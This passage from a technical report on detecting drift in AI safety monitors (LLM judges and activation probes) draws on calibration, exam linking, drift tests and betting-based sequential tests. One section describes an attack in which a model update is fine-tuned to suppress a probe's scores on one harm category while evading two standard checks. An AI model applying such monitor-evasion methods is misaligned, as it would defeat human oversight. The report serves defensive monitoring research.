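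Laboratories instead adjust an instrument's calibration interval based on its record. The International Organization of Legal Metrology's (OIML) *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007) includes a "staircase" method and one based on control charts. The staircase method lengthens the next interval if an instrument passes calibration comfortably and shortens it if the instrument fails. A related measure, JCGM's *stability of a measuring instrument*, can be expressed as the time an instrument takes to change by a stated amount.

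These methods assume that past stability predicts future stability. That is reasonable for a spring that weakens slowly but not for a probe, which can stay stable for a year and then become useless on the day of a model update. A team that controls the updates should therefore check the probe on the day of each one rather than at scheduled intervals. Scheduled checks make sense only for hosted models, whose update dates the team doesn't know, and even there the staircase method would keep lengthening the interval until a check found a problem.

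How often a team checks a hosted judge should depend on how many decisions an alarm would cast doubt on and how long changes last. If a judge screens a million conversations a day and the team checks it weekly, an alarm casts doubt on up to seven million decisions. The change that Vasilyev found in Claude Sonnet 5 lasted four days, disappeared for one and returned for two. With one reading a day, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations on those six days would have raised the expected EWMA to 0.99 at most, just below its limit of 1. A chart designed for lasting shifts is likely to miss temporary ones, so a team that wants to catch them needs several readings a day or a larger reference set.

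### Running the old and new instruments together

When a laboratory replaces an instrument, it can measure the same quantity with both the old and new ones for a while and compare the readings. The satellite record of the Sun's brightness depends on such overlaps. Since 1978, successive satellites have measured the power of sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square metre. Their absolute readings have differed by several watts per square metre, more than the Sun's output varies over its eleven-year cycle. Researchers therefore estimate the offset between two instruments from periods when both were in orbit, and use it to join their records.

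The record has one gap between its best instruments. ACRIM1 stopped in 1989, and its successor ACRIM2 started only in 1991 because the loss of the space shuttle Challenger delayed its launch. Two less accurate instruments covered the gap, but their readings drifted apart. Willson (1997), in *Total Solar Irradiance Trend During Solar Cycles 21 and 22*, joined the records and found that the Sun brightened slightly between two successive minima of its cycle. Fröhlich and Lean (1998), in *The Sun's Total Irradiance*, corrected the bridging instruments differently and found no significant trend. A few months of overlap in orbit would have settled most of this disagreement, and no later measurement can replace that missing data.

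For judges, running both versions is simple as long as the old one is still available. The team scores the same transcripts with both versions and averages the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, about 1,000 transcripts are enough to estimate the average offset to within 0.05 points at 95% confidence. The team can also see which kinds of transcript had the largest score changes. It needs this breakdown because a single offset corrects only a judge whose scores have all shifted by the same amount, and would have been nearly useless for Gemma.

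For a probe, the team must keep a copy of the old model running and feed the same text to both models. This is easy for a monitor that reads prompts, but harder for an AI agent, because the old and new models take different actions and soon face different situations. Replaying one stored transcript through both models keeps the text identical, but then at least one of them is processing text it didn't generate.

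Both solar instruments measure the same Sun, so an offset between their readings comes from the instruments. When a team compares readings from an "evaluation awareness" probe on two models, the offset it would normally subtract could be a real difference between the models, which is the change it wants to find.

The overlap also has to happen while the old instrument is still available. Teams that rely on Perspective and don't run a replacement alongside it before it shuts down will have the same problem as the solar researchers with the gap in their record.

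### Calibrating without a standard

When there are too many sensors to visit and no reference to compare them with, blind calibration uses relations among the sensors' readings. Balzano and Nowak (2007), in *Blind Calibration of Sensor Networks*, assume that each sensor multiplies the true value by an unknown gain, and that the true values follow a known pattern across the sensors because neighbouring places have related conditions. Correcting the readings to fit that pattern then recovers the gains, up to a common factor.

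Three thermometers along a valley show how this works. Assume that the true temperature in the middle is always the average of those at the two ends. If $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are the readings, and $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are the corrections that turn them into true values, then at every moment

$$\alpha_1y_1-2\alpha_2y_2+\alpha_3y_3=0$$

The readings are 10, 15.4 and 18 one morning and 12, 12.1 and 10 that evening. Setting $\alpha_1=1$ leaves two equations with two unknowns, which give $\alpha_2=0.91$ and $\alpha_3=1$. This shows, without a reference thermometer, that the middle thermometer reads 10% too high.

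Doubling all three corrections also satisfies the equation. If every thermometer in the valley read 10% too high, the readings would still fit the pattern and the method would not detect the error. Balzano and Nowak prove that the gains can be recovered, except for this common factor, if there are slightly more sensors than the signal requires. Constant offsets are harder to recover, because the method cannot detect offsets that themselves fit the pattern. Balzano and Nowak tested the method on simulated data and on measurements from deployed sensor networks, where the assumed pattern holds only approximately.

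A company with several monitors on the same traffic could try something similar. If two judges and a probe normally rank conversations in nearly the same order, and the probe's ranking then diverges from both judges', the probe is the most likely to have drifted. NIST (2019) lists regular use of a second, separately calibrated instrument as one of its quality checks for laboratories. This check works best between monitors that are unlikely to fail together. For example, an update that rotates the monitored model's activations affects a probe but not a judge that reads only text, provided both score stored text.

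The analogy is weakest in assuming that the usual pattern across instruments will persist. Physics gives some reason to expect temperatures along a valley to vary smoothly next year too, but the usual relation between a probe and a judge is known only from past data. A new kind of misuse can change that relation while both instruments stay the same. Instruments can also share a source of error. Two judges from the same developer may both become more lenient in the same month, and three probes on one model all depend on the same weights, so agreement among such instruments is weak evidence that any of them is right.

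### Linking through common cases

Examiners can't give the same test every year, because pupils would learn the questions. They write a new form, keep some of the old questions in it, and use these common items to put both years' results on one scale. In the simplest model, a pupil of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

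The model depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so each year's scale needs an arbitrary zero, usually the ability of that year's average pupil. If this year's pupils are better by 0.3 on average, every question used in both years will appear 0.3 easier. The average change in these questions therefore measures how much better this year's pupils are.

| Common question | Difficulty last year | Difficulty this year | Change |
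|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| E | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

Question E has drifted, perhaps because it leaked or because teachers now cover its topic. The average change over all five questions is 0.48, which overstates the pupils' progress by more than half. The median is still 0.3, and comparing each question with the others shows which one to drop.

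A question's difficulty can change even when its wording stays the same. In 1986 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a recurring US survey of what pupils know, found an implausibly large drop in reading scores at ages 9 and 17 since 1984. The questions used in both years had the same wording but appeared in different booklets, with different neighbouring questions and time limits. In 1988 the survey gave the old and new booklets to comparable groups of pupils, and Beaton and Zwick (1990) conclude in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that the new format accounted for much of the drop. Beaton advised against altering a measure that is being used to track change.

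The score of a reference prompt can also depend on the text around it. If the default system message in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changes, for example, a probe that scores the same prompt before and after the change is scoring different text. A judge that normally receives one transcript per request may score that transcript differently when it receives ten at once. The team should therefore store the model's whole input along with the transcript, and treat a change in formatting as a change of instrument.

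Common cases can also reveal whether a judge has been trained on them. If a new judge improves by 12 points on cases that have been public for a year but by only 2 on comparable private ones, its developer may have trained it on the public cases. An examiner can estimate the difficulty of each question precisely because thousands of pupils answer it. But a team usually has only one judge, and running it a thousand times measures how that judge scores a case, not how hard the case is for judges in general. An odd result on a single case is therefore harder to interpret than one on an exam question, and only groups of cases give reliable evidence.

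### How a reference set ages

A reference set can stop being a good standard even though its stored texts don't change, and the control charts may not show it.

Reference labels depend on a policy, and policies change. The first version of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, released in 2023, sorted harmful text into six categories. The third version, released in 2024, had fourteen, including one for false claims about how elections work. A transcript with such a claim could have been correctly labelled safe under the old list and harmful under the new one. A judge that follows the new policy would then appear to have become too strict when checked against the old labels. Each label should therefore include the version of the policy used to assign it, much as JCGM asks for the date of a reference.

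The people who apply a labeling policy can also become stricter or more lenient over time. Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, studied trained raters who marked the writing of 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days. Raters marked the first day's work again at the end, and ten had become significantly more severe or more lenient. If this can happen in seven days, labels from 2024 and 2026 may well follow different standards even under the same written policy. The same check works for transcripts. Whenever people label new cases, the team can mix in some old ones without telling them, then compare their labels for the old cases with the original labels.

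Live cases also become less like the reference set over time. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, define judge drift as a loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the intended human policy as the stream of cases changes. In this report's terms, that is mostly input drift, sometimes combined with a change of policy. It is easy to confuse with instrument drift because both lower the judge's agreement with people.

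Their experiment shows how a calibration can become outdated. They fed judge models streams of 500 turns from online-shopping conversations, which people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. At several points, a program rewrote the judge's prompt to fit the human scores available so far. After turn 214, the mix of high and low scores changed abruptly. For streams that began with mostly low scores, the table gives the reduction in error compared with a judge that kept its original prompt.

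| Judge and method of rewriting | Before the change | Just after it | After the next rewrite | End of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, new scoring rubrics | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 4, new rules and examples | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |

With the new rubrics, GPT-5.4-nano at first did much better than with the original prompt and later did worse, although neither the model nor its prompt had changed between the two measurements. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that the rubrics had become too specialised to the earlier cases, but the experiment doesn't prove this. Later rewrites partly reversed the decline. Rewriting the rubrics whenever the error on the last 20 labelled turns reached a limit gave an overall error of 0.47 points, compared with 0.53 for rewriting them on a fixed schedule. The test used one dataset and three samples of each kind of stream, and the judge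 received an error-free human score immediately after every turn, which no deployed system does.

A control chart on a fixed reference set would have missed the drop just after turn 214. No rewrite happened between the two measurements, and an unchanged judge gives unchanged cases the same scores, apart from noise. To detect this kind of ageing, a team has to sample new cases from live traffic and have people label them. Tests on unlabelled live inputs can show that the traffic has changed, but not whether the judge still handles it well.

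Finally, a reference text can enter training data, a problem that the reference weights for a balance don't have. A judge's provider may train the next version on a published dataset, and a company may fine-tune the monitored model on prompts from a probe's reference set. Scores on those cases then no longer represent scores on new ones. Keeping the set private helps, although using it with a hosted judge means sending it to the provider each time. Laboratories protect their best standards by using lesser ones for daily work, and NIST (2019) advises US states to send their own standards back for recalibration for reasons that include control charts showing them to be out of control. A safety team could keep a second labelled set and score it only when the everyday set gives a suspicious result.

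A reference set therefore needs new cases, but replacing it outright would break the record. An overlap between the old and new sets keeps the record continuous, as it does for satellites and school tests. Before retiring the old set, the team scores both sets with the same judge version in the same week. If the old set averages 6.0 and the new one 5.4, the 0.6 difference comes from the cases, since the judge was the same. If an updated judge later gives the new set an average of 5.9, its scores have risen by 0.5, and the old set would have averaged about 6.5. This holds only if the update affects both sets equally, so each should contain the same mix of harms and of easy and difficult cases.

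Each replacement adds its own error. If each link is uncertain by 0.05 points and the errors are independent, a chain of nine links is uncertain by 0.15, so a comparison between the first year and the last is three times less precise than one between neighbouring sets. If the team replaces a quarter of the cases at a time and keeps a small private core that never changes, it can compare the first and last years directly as well as through the chain. The core will slowly become less typical of live traffic, but the team can still use it to check whether the judge's scoring has changed.

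## Drift tests from machine-learning monitoring

A control chart follows a single number, such as a judge's average score on a reference set. Machine-learning teams more often compare the whole distribution of recent inputs or scores with an older sample. These comparisons need no labels and can run on live traffic, but a difference found there doesn't show whether the cases or the monitor changed.

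### Comparing two samples

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the score at which two samples differ most. If $F_{\text{old}}(z)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(z)$ are the shares of old and new scores at or below $z$, the test statistic is

$$D=\max_z\,\lvert F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)\rvert$$

With 1,000 scores in each sample, $D$ has to exceed about 0.061 to be significant at the 5% level.

Banks use a different measure, the population stability index (PSI), to check whether their customers still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. It sorts values into bands and compares the old share of cases in each band, $q_j$, with the new share, $P_j$. The formula, as given by du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, is

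$$\text{PSI}=\sum_j (P_j-q_j)\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}$$

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

Suppose a probe with a threshold of 0.7 produces these scores in two different weeks.

| Score | Old week | New week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 15% | 18% | 0.005 |
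| 0.4 to 0.7 | 13% | 17% | 0.011 |
| 0.7 and above | 2% | 5% | 0.027 |

The PSI is 0.059, so by the rule of thumb nothing substantial has changed, although the probe now flags two and a half times as many cases. The largest gap between the cumulative shares at the edges of the bands is 0.10, so with 1,000 cases a week the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects a clear change. Neither measure depends on where the threshold lies.

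Another measure that du Pisanie and colleagues review does better in this example. It compares the largest relative change in any band, here 150% in the top one, with a limit chosen by the user. They warn that it reacts strongly to changes in small groups. For a monitor this is an advantage, because the cases that trigger alarms are the small group above the threshold.

Large samples make significance tests too sensitive. If the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50% to 50.5% between two samples of 100,000, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although few analysts would act on such a change. The PSI's fixed limits don't depend on the sample size or the number of bands, and the index becomes infinite if a band is empty in one sample.

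Activations are vectors, so they need a test that compares many numbers at once. A kernel two-sample test starts from a function $k(x,y)$ that is near 1 for similar vectors and near 0 for distant ones. If $x$ stands for old cases and $y$ for new ones, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, whose standard estimator appears in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), is

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

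where the bars are averages over pairs of different cases. It is close to zero if cases from different samples are as similar as cases from the same sample. To see how large a value chance can produce, the analyst pools the samples, splits them at random many times and recalculates the statistic for each split.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such tests on image datasets altered in known ways. The best approach was to run a trained classifier on both samples and test each output separately, with a correction for the number of tests. Kernel tests on the raw data become slow for large samples and lose power when the vectors have many coordinates.

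*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes how Fiddler, a commercial monitoring platform, detects drift in text. A language model turns each text into a vector, and an algorithm groups the old vectors into clusters. The platform then assigns each new text to the nearest cluster and compares each cluster's share of the old and new texts, much as the PSI compares bands. Adding clusters made the method more sensitive, but the gain levelled off between 6 and 10 clusters.

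### Estimates from a classifier's outputs

Some methods also estimate what the change means. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. It flags 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. Since the classifier is the same, the patient population must have changed, and the paper's method estimates how many patients now have pneumonia.

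Their method assumes that sick patients' X-rays look the same as before, and so do healthy patients'. Only the proportions change, which is called label shift. The classifier's error rates then carry over from the old data. For a monitor with true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$, on traffic with a harmful share $\pi$, the share of cases flagged is

$$r=\pi t+(1-\pi)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{r-f}{t-f}$$

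If $t$ is 75%, $f$ is 1% and the monitor flags 4.7% of traffic, then $\pi$ is 3.7/74, or 5%. With more than two classes, a matrix of error rates replaces $t$ and $f$. The method works even with a poor classifier, as long as its outputs differ enough between the classes for the matrix to be invertible.

A second kind of estimate uses the classifier's confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called average thresholded confidence. It uses old labelled data to set a confidence threshold, so that the share of cases above the threshold equals the classifier's accuracy. If a monitor is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled cases, 900 of them lie above the threshold. If only 820 of the next 1,000 unlabelled cases do, the estimated accuracy is 82%. In the paper's experiments, mostly on images, the method's estimates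 were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Like the label-shift estimate, this one works only if part of the old relationship still holds, in this case the link between confidence and accuracy. A change to the model can break that link. In the simulated-noise experiment, a toxicity classifier's performance fell to chance while its confidence stayed high.

### Why live scores can't show what moved

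Lipton and colleagues could attribute the change to the patients because the classifier had stayed the same. After its monitored model is updated, a team can't make the same inference from its probe, because the live scores depend on both the cases and the instrument. Different combinations of changes in the two can produce the same flag rate.

| | Harmful share | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Flag rate |
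|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1% | 70% | 1% | 1.69% |
| More misuse | 3% | 70% | 1% | 3.07% |
| Changed instrument | 1% | 70% | 2.39% | 3.07% |
| Some of each | 2% | 70% | 1.70% | 3.07% |

The team observes only the last column. With more live data, it could measure the 3.07% more precisely but still couldn't tell which row is true. Testing the whole distribution of scores has the same weakness, because a change in the cases could produce the same distribution as a change in the instrument.

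The label-shift formula can give a badly wrong answer when error rates have changed. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful both before and after the Mistral update that caused the largest failure Shire and Kim measured. The flag rate then rises from 1.05% to 15.2%, almost entirely because of false alarms. With the old error rates, the formula estimates that 37% of prompts are harmful, so the team would wrongly conclude that misuse had risen sharply.

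Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer, which tells the team that one of the method's assumptions has failed. After the Mistral update that made the probe more permissive, the probe would flag about 0.09% of the same traffic. The old probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, so the formula would give a negative harmful share. The team wouldn't know which assumption had failed. The probe might have changed, or the harmless prompts might have become less like harmful ones.

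Banks face the same ambiguity. Suppose a credit model treats customers with more than two credit enquiries in two months as risky. A new lender then looks up the whole population for a marketing campaign, adding an enquiry to everyone's record. This makes customers look riskier even though their real risk hasn't changed. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, stability measures can't distinguish this from a real change in the customers, so the bank has to investigate the cause.

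A team can tell a change in the instrument from a change in the traffic by holding one of them fixed. If it scores the same stored prompts before and after an update, any difference beyond the instrument's usual noise comes from the instrument. To test the traffic instead, the team needs an instrument that the update doesn't affect. For text, this can be a separate, frozen embedding model used with the clustering method of Gupta and colleagues. Some of the embeddings they tested came from models hosted by OpenAI, though, and a hosted model could change too. The team would then mistake that change for drift in the traffic, unless it also re-embedded some stored texts to check for it.

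### Testing an update on stored prompts

Once the cases are fixed, the monitor's designer still has to choose which statistic to calculate from their scores. Shire and Kim compared five checks on the nine first-phase cells of their study. They fitted a probe at every second layer of each model, which gave 156 layer cells. A layer cell counted as damaged if its false-positive rate on separate benign prompts at least doubled or halved. Across 1,000 splits between stored and separate prompts, an average of 103 layer cells were damaged and 53 were not.

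| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | over 90% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of false positives | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule applies Duan's criteria for a stale probe. It missed nearly all the damage because the updates mostly preserved the ranking, and it is the only one of the five checks that needs labelled harmful prompts.

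The estimated-rate check starts from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the benign scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of them at or above the threshold $T$ is

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Shire and Kim calculate this share for the old model's scores on the stored prompts, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and for the new model's, with $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$. They then divide the new share by the old:

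$$G=\frac{1-\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\bigr)}{1-\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\bigr)}$$

The check raises a flag if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier bell-curve example, an update moved the benign mean from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1. $G$ is then 4.8, which raises a flag. In eight of the nine first-phase cells, the benign scores had a heavier upper tail than a bell curve. This causes error in the estimates, but dividing one by the other should cancel part of it.

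Counting how many stored prompts reach the threshold is simpler and worked about as well. But at a 1% target only about ten of 1,000 prompts reach it, so the count depends on very few cases, while the mean and standard deviation use all 1,000. With only 200 stored prompts, Shire and Kim found that the estimate separated damaged cells from undamaged ones better than the count did.

Both methods make mistakes, mainly when the true change is close to a factor of two. The estimate found almost all the damaged layers after the Mistral and Gemma updates, which raised the false-positive rate most. It found only about one of the three damaged layers after the Qwen2.5 update, which changed that rate least. The overall percentages are less certain than 156 cells would suggest, because the cells come from only seven updates. Shire and Kim give no intervals for these percentages.

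The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised a false alarm on nearly half of the undamaged cells because it tests whether the distribution has changed, not how much the change affects the false-positive rate. With 1,000 stored prompts, a shift in the mean of 0.15 standard deviations is enough to make $D$ significant at the 5% level. If the threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate, that shift raises the rate to only about 1.5%. A shift of 0.27 standard deviations would double the rate to 2%.

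The test can also miss damage. If the mean stays the same and the spread grows by 13%, the false-positive rate doubles, but $D$ is only about 0.03, half the value required for the test to detect drift. This happens because $D$ depends mostly on the middle of the distribution, while the threshold lies far out in the tail. Such cases must have been rare here, since the test missed few damaged cells.

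Thresholded confidence did better than its row in the table suggests. When the researchers ranked the cells by each check's statistic instead of applying a fixed cut-off, thresholded confidence separated damaged from undamaged cells slightly better than the estimated rate did (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952). A different cut-off would have helped, but a developer has to choose the cut-off before knowing which updates did damage.

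Comparing activations directly is an unreliable way to detect drift in a probe. Shire and Kim also calculated centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity measure that equals 1 when representations are identical up to rotation and scale. It was at least 0.993 at every layer between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, yet the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled. A kernel test on activations would probably have the opposite problem and flag every update, because most directions in which activations can move don't affect the probe's score.

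### Harmful prompts that stop scoring high

$G$ contains no harmful scores, so it doesn't change when detection gets worse but benign scores stay the same. Suppose benign scores have mean 0 and harmful scores have mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33. An update then lowers the mean to 2 for one category of harm, which makes up a tenth of the harmful prompts. Detection in that category falls from 75% to 37%, while $G$ stays at exactly 1. Overall AUROC falls by only 0.006, so the AUROC rule doesn't flag the change either.

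Shire and Kim showed that an attacker could cause this kind of failure on purpose. Acting as an attacker who produces the update and knows the probe, they trained adapters for a Mistral model to lower the probe's scores on one category of harmful prompts while keeping the model close to a clean update. At the stronger of two settings, the attack fully succeeded on one of three categories, in three of five training runs. In those runs, detection in that category fell by at least ten percentage points, and neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated rate raised a flag.

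A check using a few hundred labelled harmful prompts did catch this failure, which no number of benign prompts can reveal. The researchers set aside between 47 and 99 of these prompts for each category and measured how far detection fell in each. The check flagged all eight cases in which the stronger attack had cut detection by ten points or more, whether the threshold stayed fixed or was reset on benign prompts. It raised no false alarms on clean updates, but only because the researchers had chosen its limit to avoid them. They also designed the check after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it. It protects only the categories it covers, and only while the prompts stay secret.

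### Tracking several kinds of drift

Labels matter for live traffic too. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system that compares each new batch of comments with a reference batch on five measures: the text, attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, its toxicity predictions, and the share of all comments that are toxic but missed. The last measure requires labels. If any measure crosses its limit, the system fine-tunes the classifier on recent difficult comments.

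They tested it on two shifts. In the first, the classifier trained on older comments in the Civil Comments dataset and scored comments from 2017. In the second, it trained on one dataset and scored another, DynaHate, whose creators had collected hate speech that is difficult for classifiers.

| Measure | Limit | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between text distributions | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
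| Change in share of identity attacks | 0.005 | **+0.033** | no labels |
| Change in mean uncertainty | 0.03 | +0.007 | **+0.219** |
| Change in mean toxicity probability | 0.03 | −0.001 | **+0.141** |
| Change in share of toxic comments missed | 0.005 | **+0.012** | **+0.131** |

Values in bold crossed their limits. Xin and colleagues conclude that a general measure of text drift can miss changes that matter for safety. On Civil Comments, though, neither the text measure nor any measure based on the classifier's outputs alone crossed its limit. The two measures that did both depend on human labels, which a live system often gets late or not at all. The result therefore supports collecting labels at least as much as it supports tracking several signals.

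Detection also depends on where the limits are set. DynaHate was close to the text limit, and a limit of 0.25 would have caught it. The researchers also didn't test how often the system reacts when nothing important has changed. It has seven triggers, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 30% of harmless batches would start an unnecessary update.

Updating the classifier also exposes such a system to the identification problem. The uncertainty and toxicity measures compare new scores with reference scores, so the team has to rescore the reference batch with the updated classifier. Otherwise the team will mistake the effect of the update for a change in the comments.

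When labels are scarce, a team can choose which live cases to label first. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to distinguish new cases from old ones. The team then has people label the cases this classifier most confidently identifies as new, and checks whether the monitor gets them right. If the monitor does, the drift may well be harmless. This is a heuristic, since the most unusual cases aren't always the ones the monitor gets wrong.

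### Predicting which probes will go stale

A company with many probes, layers and customer-specific adapters may not have time to test everything on the day of an update. Duan tried to predict the change in each frozen probe's AUROC from information available before anyone evaluates the updated model. The inputs were of four kinds:

- the model, monitor, layer and type of update;
- the probe's original performance, such as its AUROC and its detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate;
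- signs of fragility, such as how little the probe can lose before it becomes unusable, or whether the fine-tuning concerns the monitor's own subject;
- the geometry of the old activations, such as the distance between the class averages and the length of the probe's weight vector.

Simple averages already predict a lot, because fine-tuning does more damage than quantization and privacy probes are more fragile than others. Duan therefore compared the learned predictors with eight lookup tables, one of which predicts the average change for the same update, layer and monitor. Each test left out a whole group of cells and measured how well the predicted order of the probes matched the true order, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. Duan decided in advance that success would require a gain of at least 0.05 in at least two of the four tests.

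| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

The predictors passed three of the four tests. They failed on unseen models, probably because the benchmark includes only two models, so each predictor had to learn from one and extrapolate to the other. A company that has just adopted a new base model would likewise have to extrapolate from its earlier ones.

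The successes may also be overstated. Every LoRA adapter in the benchmark also appears in merged form, and the two forms break nearly the same probes, so leaving out one form still keeps the other in the training data. This can help a learned predictor, which is given each adapter's purpose, but not a table indexed by the update's name. Each figure for the learned predictors is also the best of several combinations of method and inputs, which makes the narrow pass on unseen monitors less convincing.

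The ranking could still save work by helping a team choose which probes to test, a role Duan describes as "triage, not certification". If the team had time to test only 30% of its probes, following the predictions would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives Duan tried.

Two facts justify that restriction. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% of Duan's cells had a big drop, so a budget that covers only 30% of the cells would miss at least three in ten of the failures, even with a perfect ranking. The inputs also describe the old model and the kind of update, not the weights that training produced, so two adapters with the same stated purpose would get the same prediction for a given probe even if one came from an attacker.

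The predictor also forecasts AUROC, so even a perfect forecast would have missed all 11 threshold failures that Shire and Kim found in their 18 main tests. A team can find those failures without new labels by running about a thousand stored benign prompts through the new model once. It can reasonably run that check on every probe and use the predictions to decide which probes to give the slower labelled tests first.

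## Telling a changed judge from a changed system

When a product's average judged score falls, live scores can't show whether the product got worse or the judge got harsher. Li proposes giving the judge a second stream of cases that the product cannot affect.

### A stream the product can't touch

Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside a reference set of answers that people have already scored. Li's main configuration has 200 of them. After every fifth live item, a program picks one of the 200 at random and sends it to whichever judge is currently in service. If $y$ is the judge's score and $h$ the human score, both between 0 and 1, the reading is the rescaled gap

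$$g=\frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

which is 0.5 when the judge and the human agree. The baseline $q$ is the average of $g$ over the whole set with the original judge.

The answers in the set are stored text, so a worse release or harder questions from users cannot change $g$. A lasting change in its average has to come from the judge, which here includes the scoring prompt, the settings and the way the provider serves the model. A steady gap doesn't show that the judge is unchanged, because it may have changed on kinds of cases that the reference set lacks. Li's test also pools all topics, so a judge that became harsher only on answers containing code would take longer to detect.

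The human scores have limited effect on the alarm. They cancel out of the average change because each $h$ is the same in the baseline and in later readings. If the judge's average on the set falls from 0.70 to 0.62, the average gap falls by 0.08 whatever scores people gave. Subtracting the human scores still helps when they track the judge's scores, because the readings then scatter less. The human scores also help the team decide which version of the judge is closer to right.

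### The trouble with checking all the time

A team that wants to detect a changed judge quickly will check after every reading, but ordinary significance tests assume a single check on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Used that way, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each further check as the data grow raises that chance. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, cites 1969 calculations by Armitage and colleagues in which the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after 5 checks, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000.

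*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found much the same in simulated surveys where the true effect was zero. Testing after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, produced a false positive in about 35% of the simulations. A test designed for continuous checking produced one in less than 5%.

According to Li, people usually monitor a judge by comparing a rolling window of recent gaps with the baseline, using a z-test at the 5% level after every new reading. On streams where nothing changed, this test raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on the other. When the judge did change partway through, 16 of 60 alarms on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second came before the change.

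For streams of 240 reference readings, these rates are higher than Armitage's figures would suggest. One likely reason is that a rolling window discards old readings, so later tests share less data with earlier ones. Stricter limits reduce false alarms, but a Shewhart control chart with limits at three standard deviations still has a 48% chance of at least one in 240 readings.

### Testing by betting

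*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a kind of test that permits constant checking. The test can be pictured as a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each reading that something has changed, at odds that are fair if nothing has. The gambler's wealth measures the evidence for a change. Statisticians call a wealth process of this kind an e-process.

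Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, worked out such bets for the average of any quantity with known limits. Li applies them to the gap. For a bet that the judge has become harsher, reading $i$ multiplies the wealth by

$$e_i=1+\lambda_i\,(q-g_i),\qquad\text{so after } n \text{ readings}\qquad W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}e_i$$

The bet $\lambda_i$ can depend on earlier readings but not on $g_i$ itself. With a baseline of 0.5 and a bet of 1, a reading of 0.4 multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and a reading of 0.6 multiplies it by 0.9. The bet can't exceed $1/(1-q)$, which is 2 here, because otherwise a single high reading could make the wealth negative. A second gambler bets on a more lenient judge, using $g_i-q$ instead of $q-g_i$.

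Li's text swaps the directions that the two formulas test for. The wealth from the first formula, labelled "below", grows when the judge becomes harsher, because a harsher judge lowers $g$, but the text implies that this formula tests for a more lenient judge. The error doesn't affect the results, because the alarm uses whichever wealth is larger.

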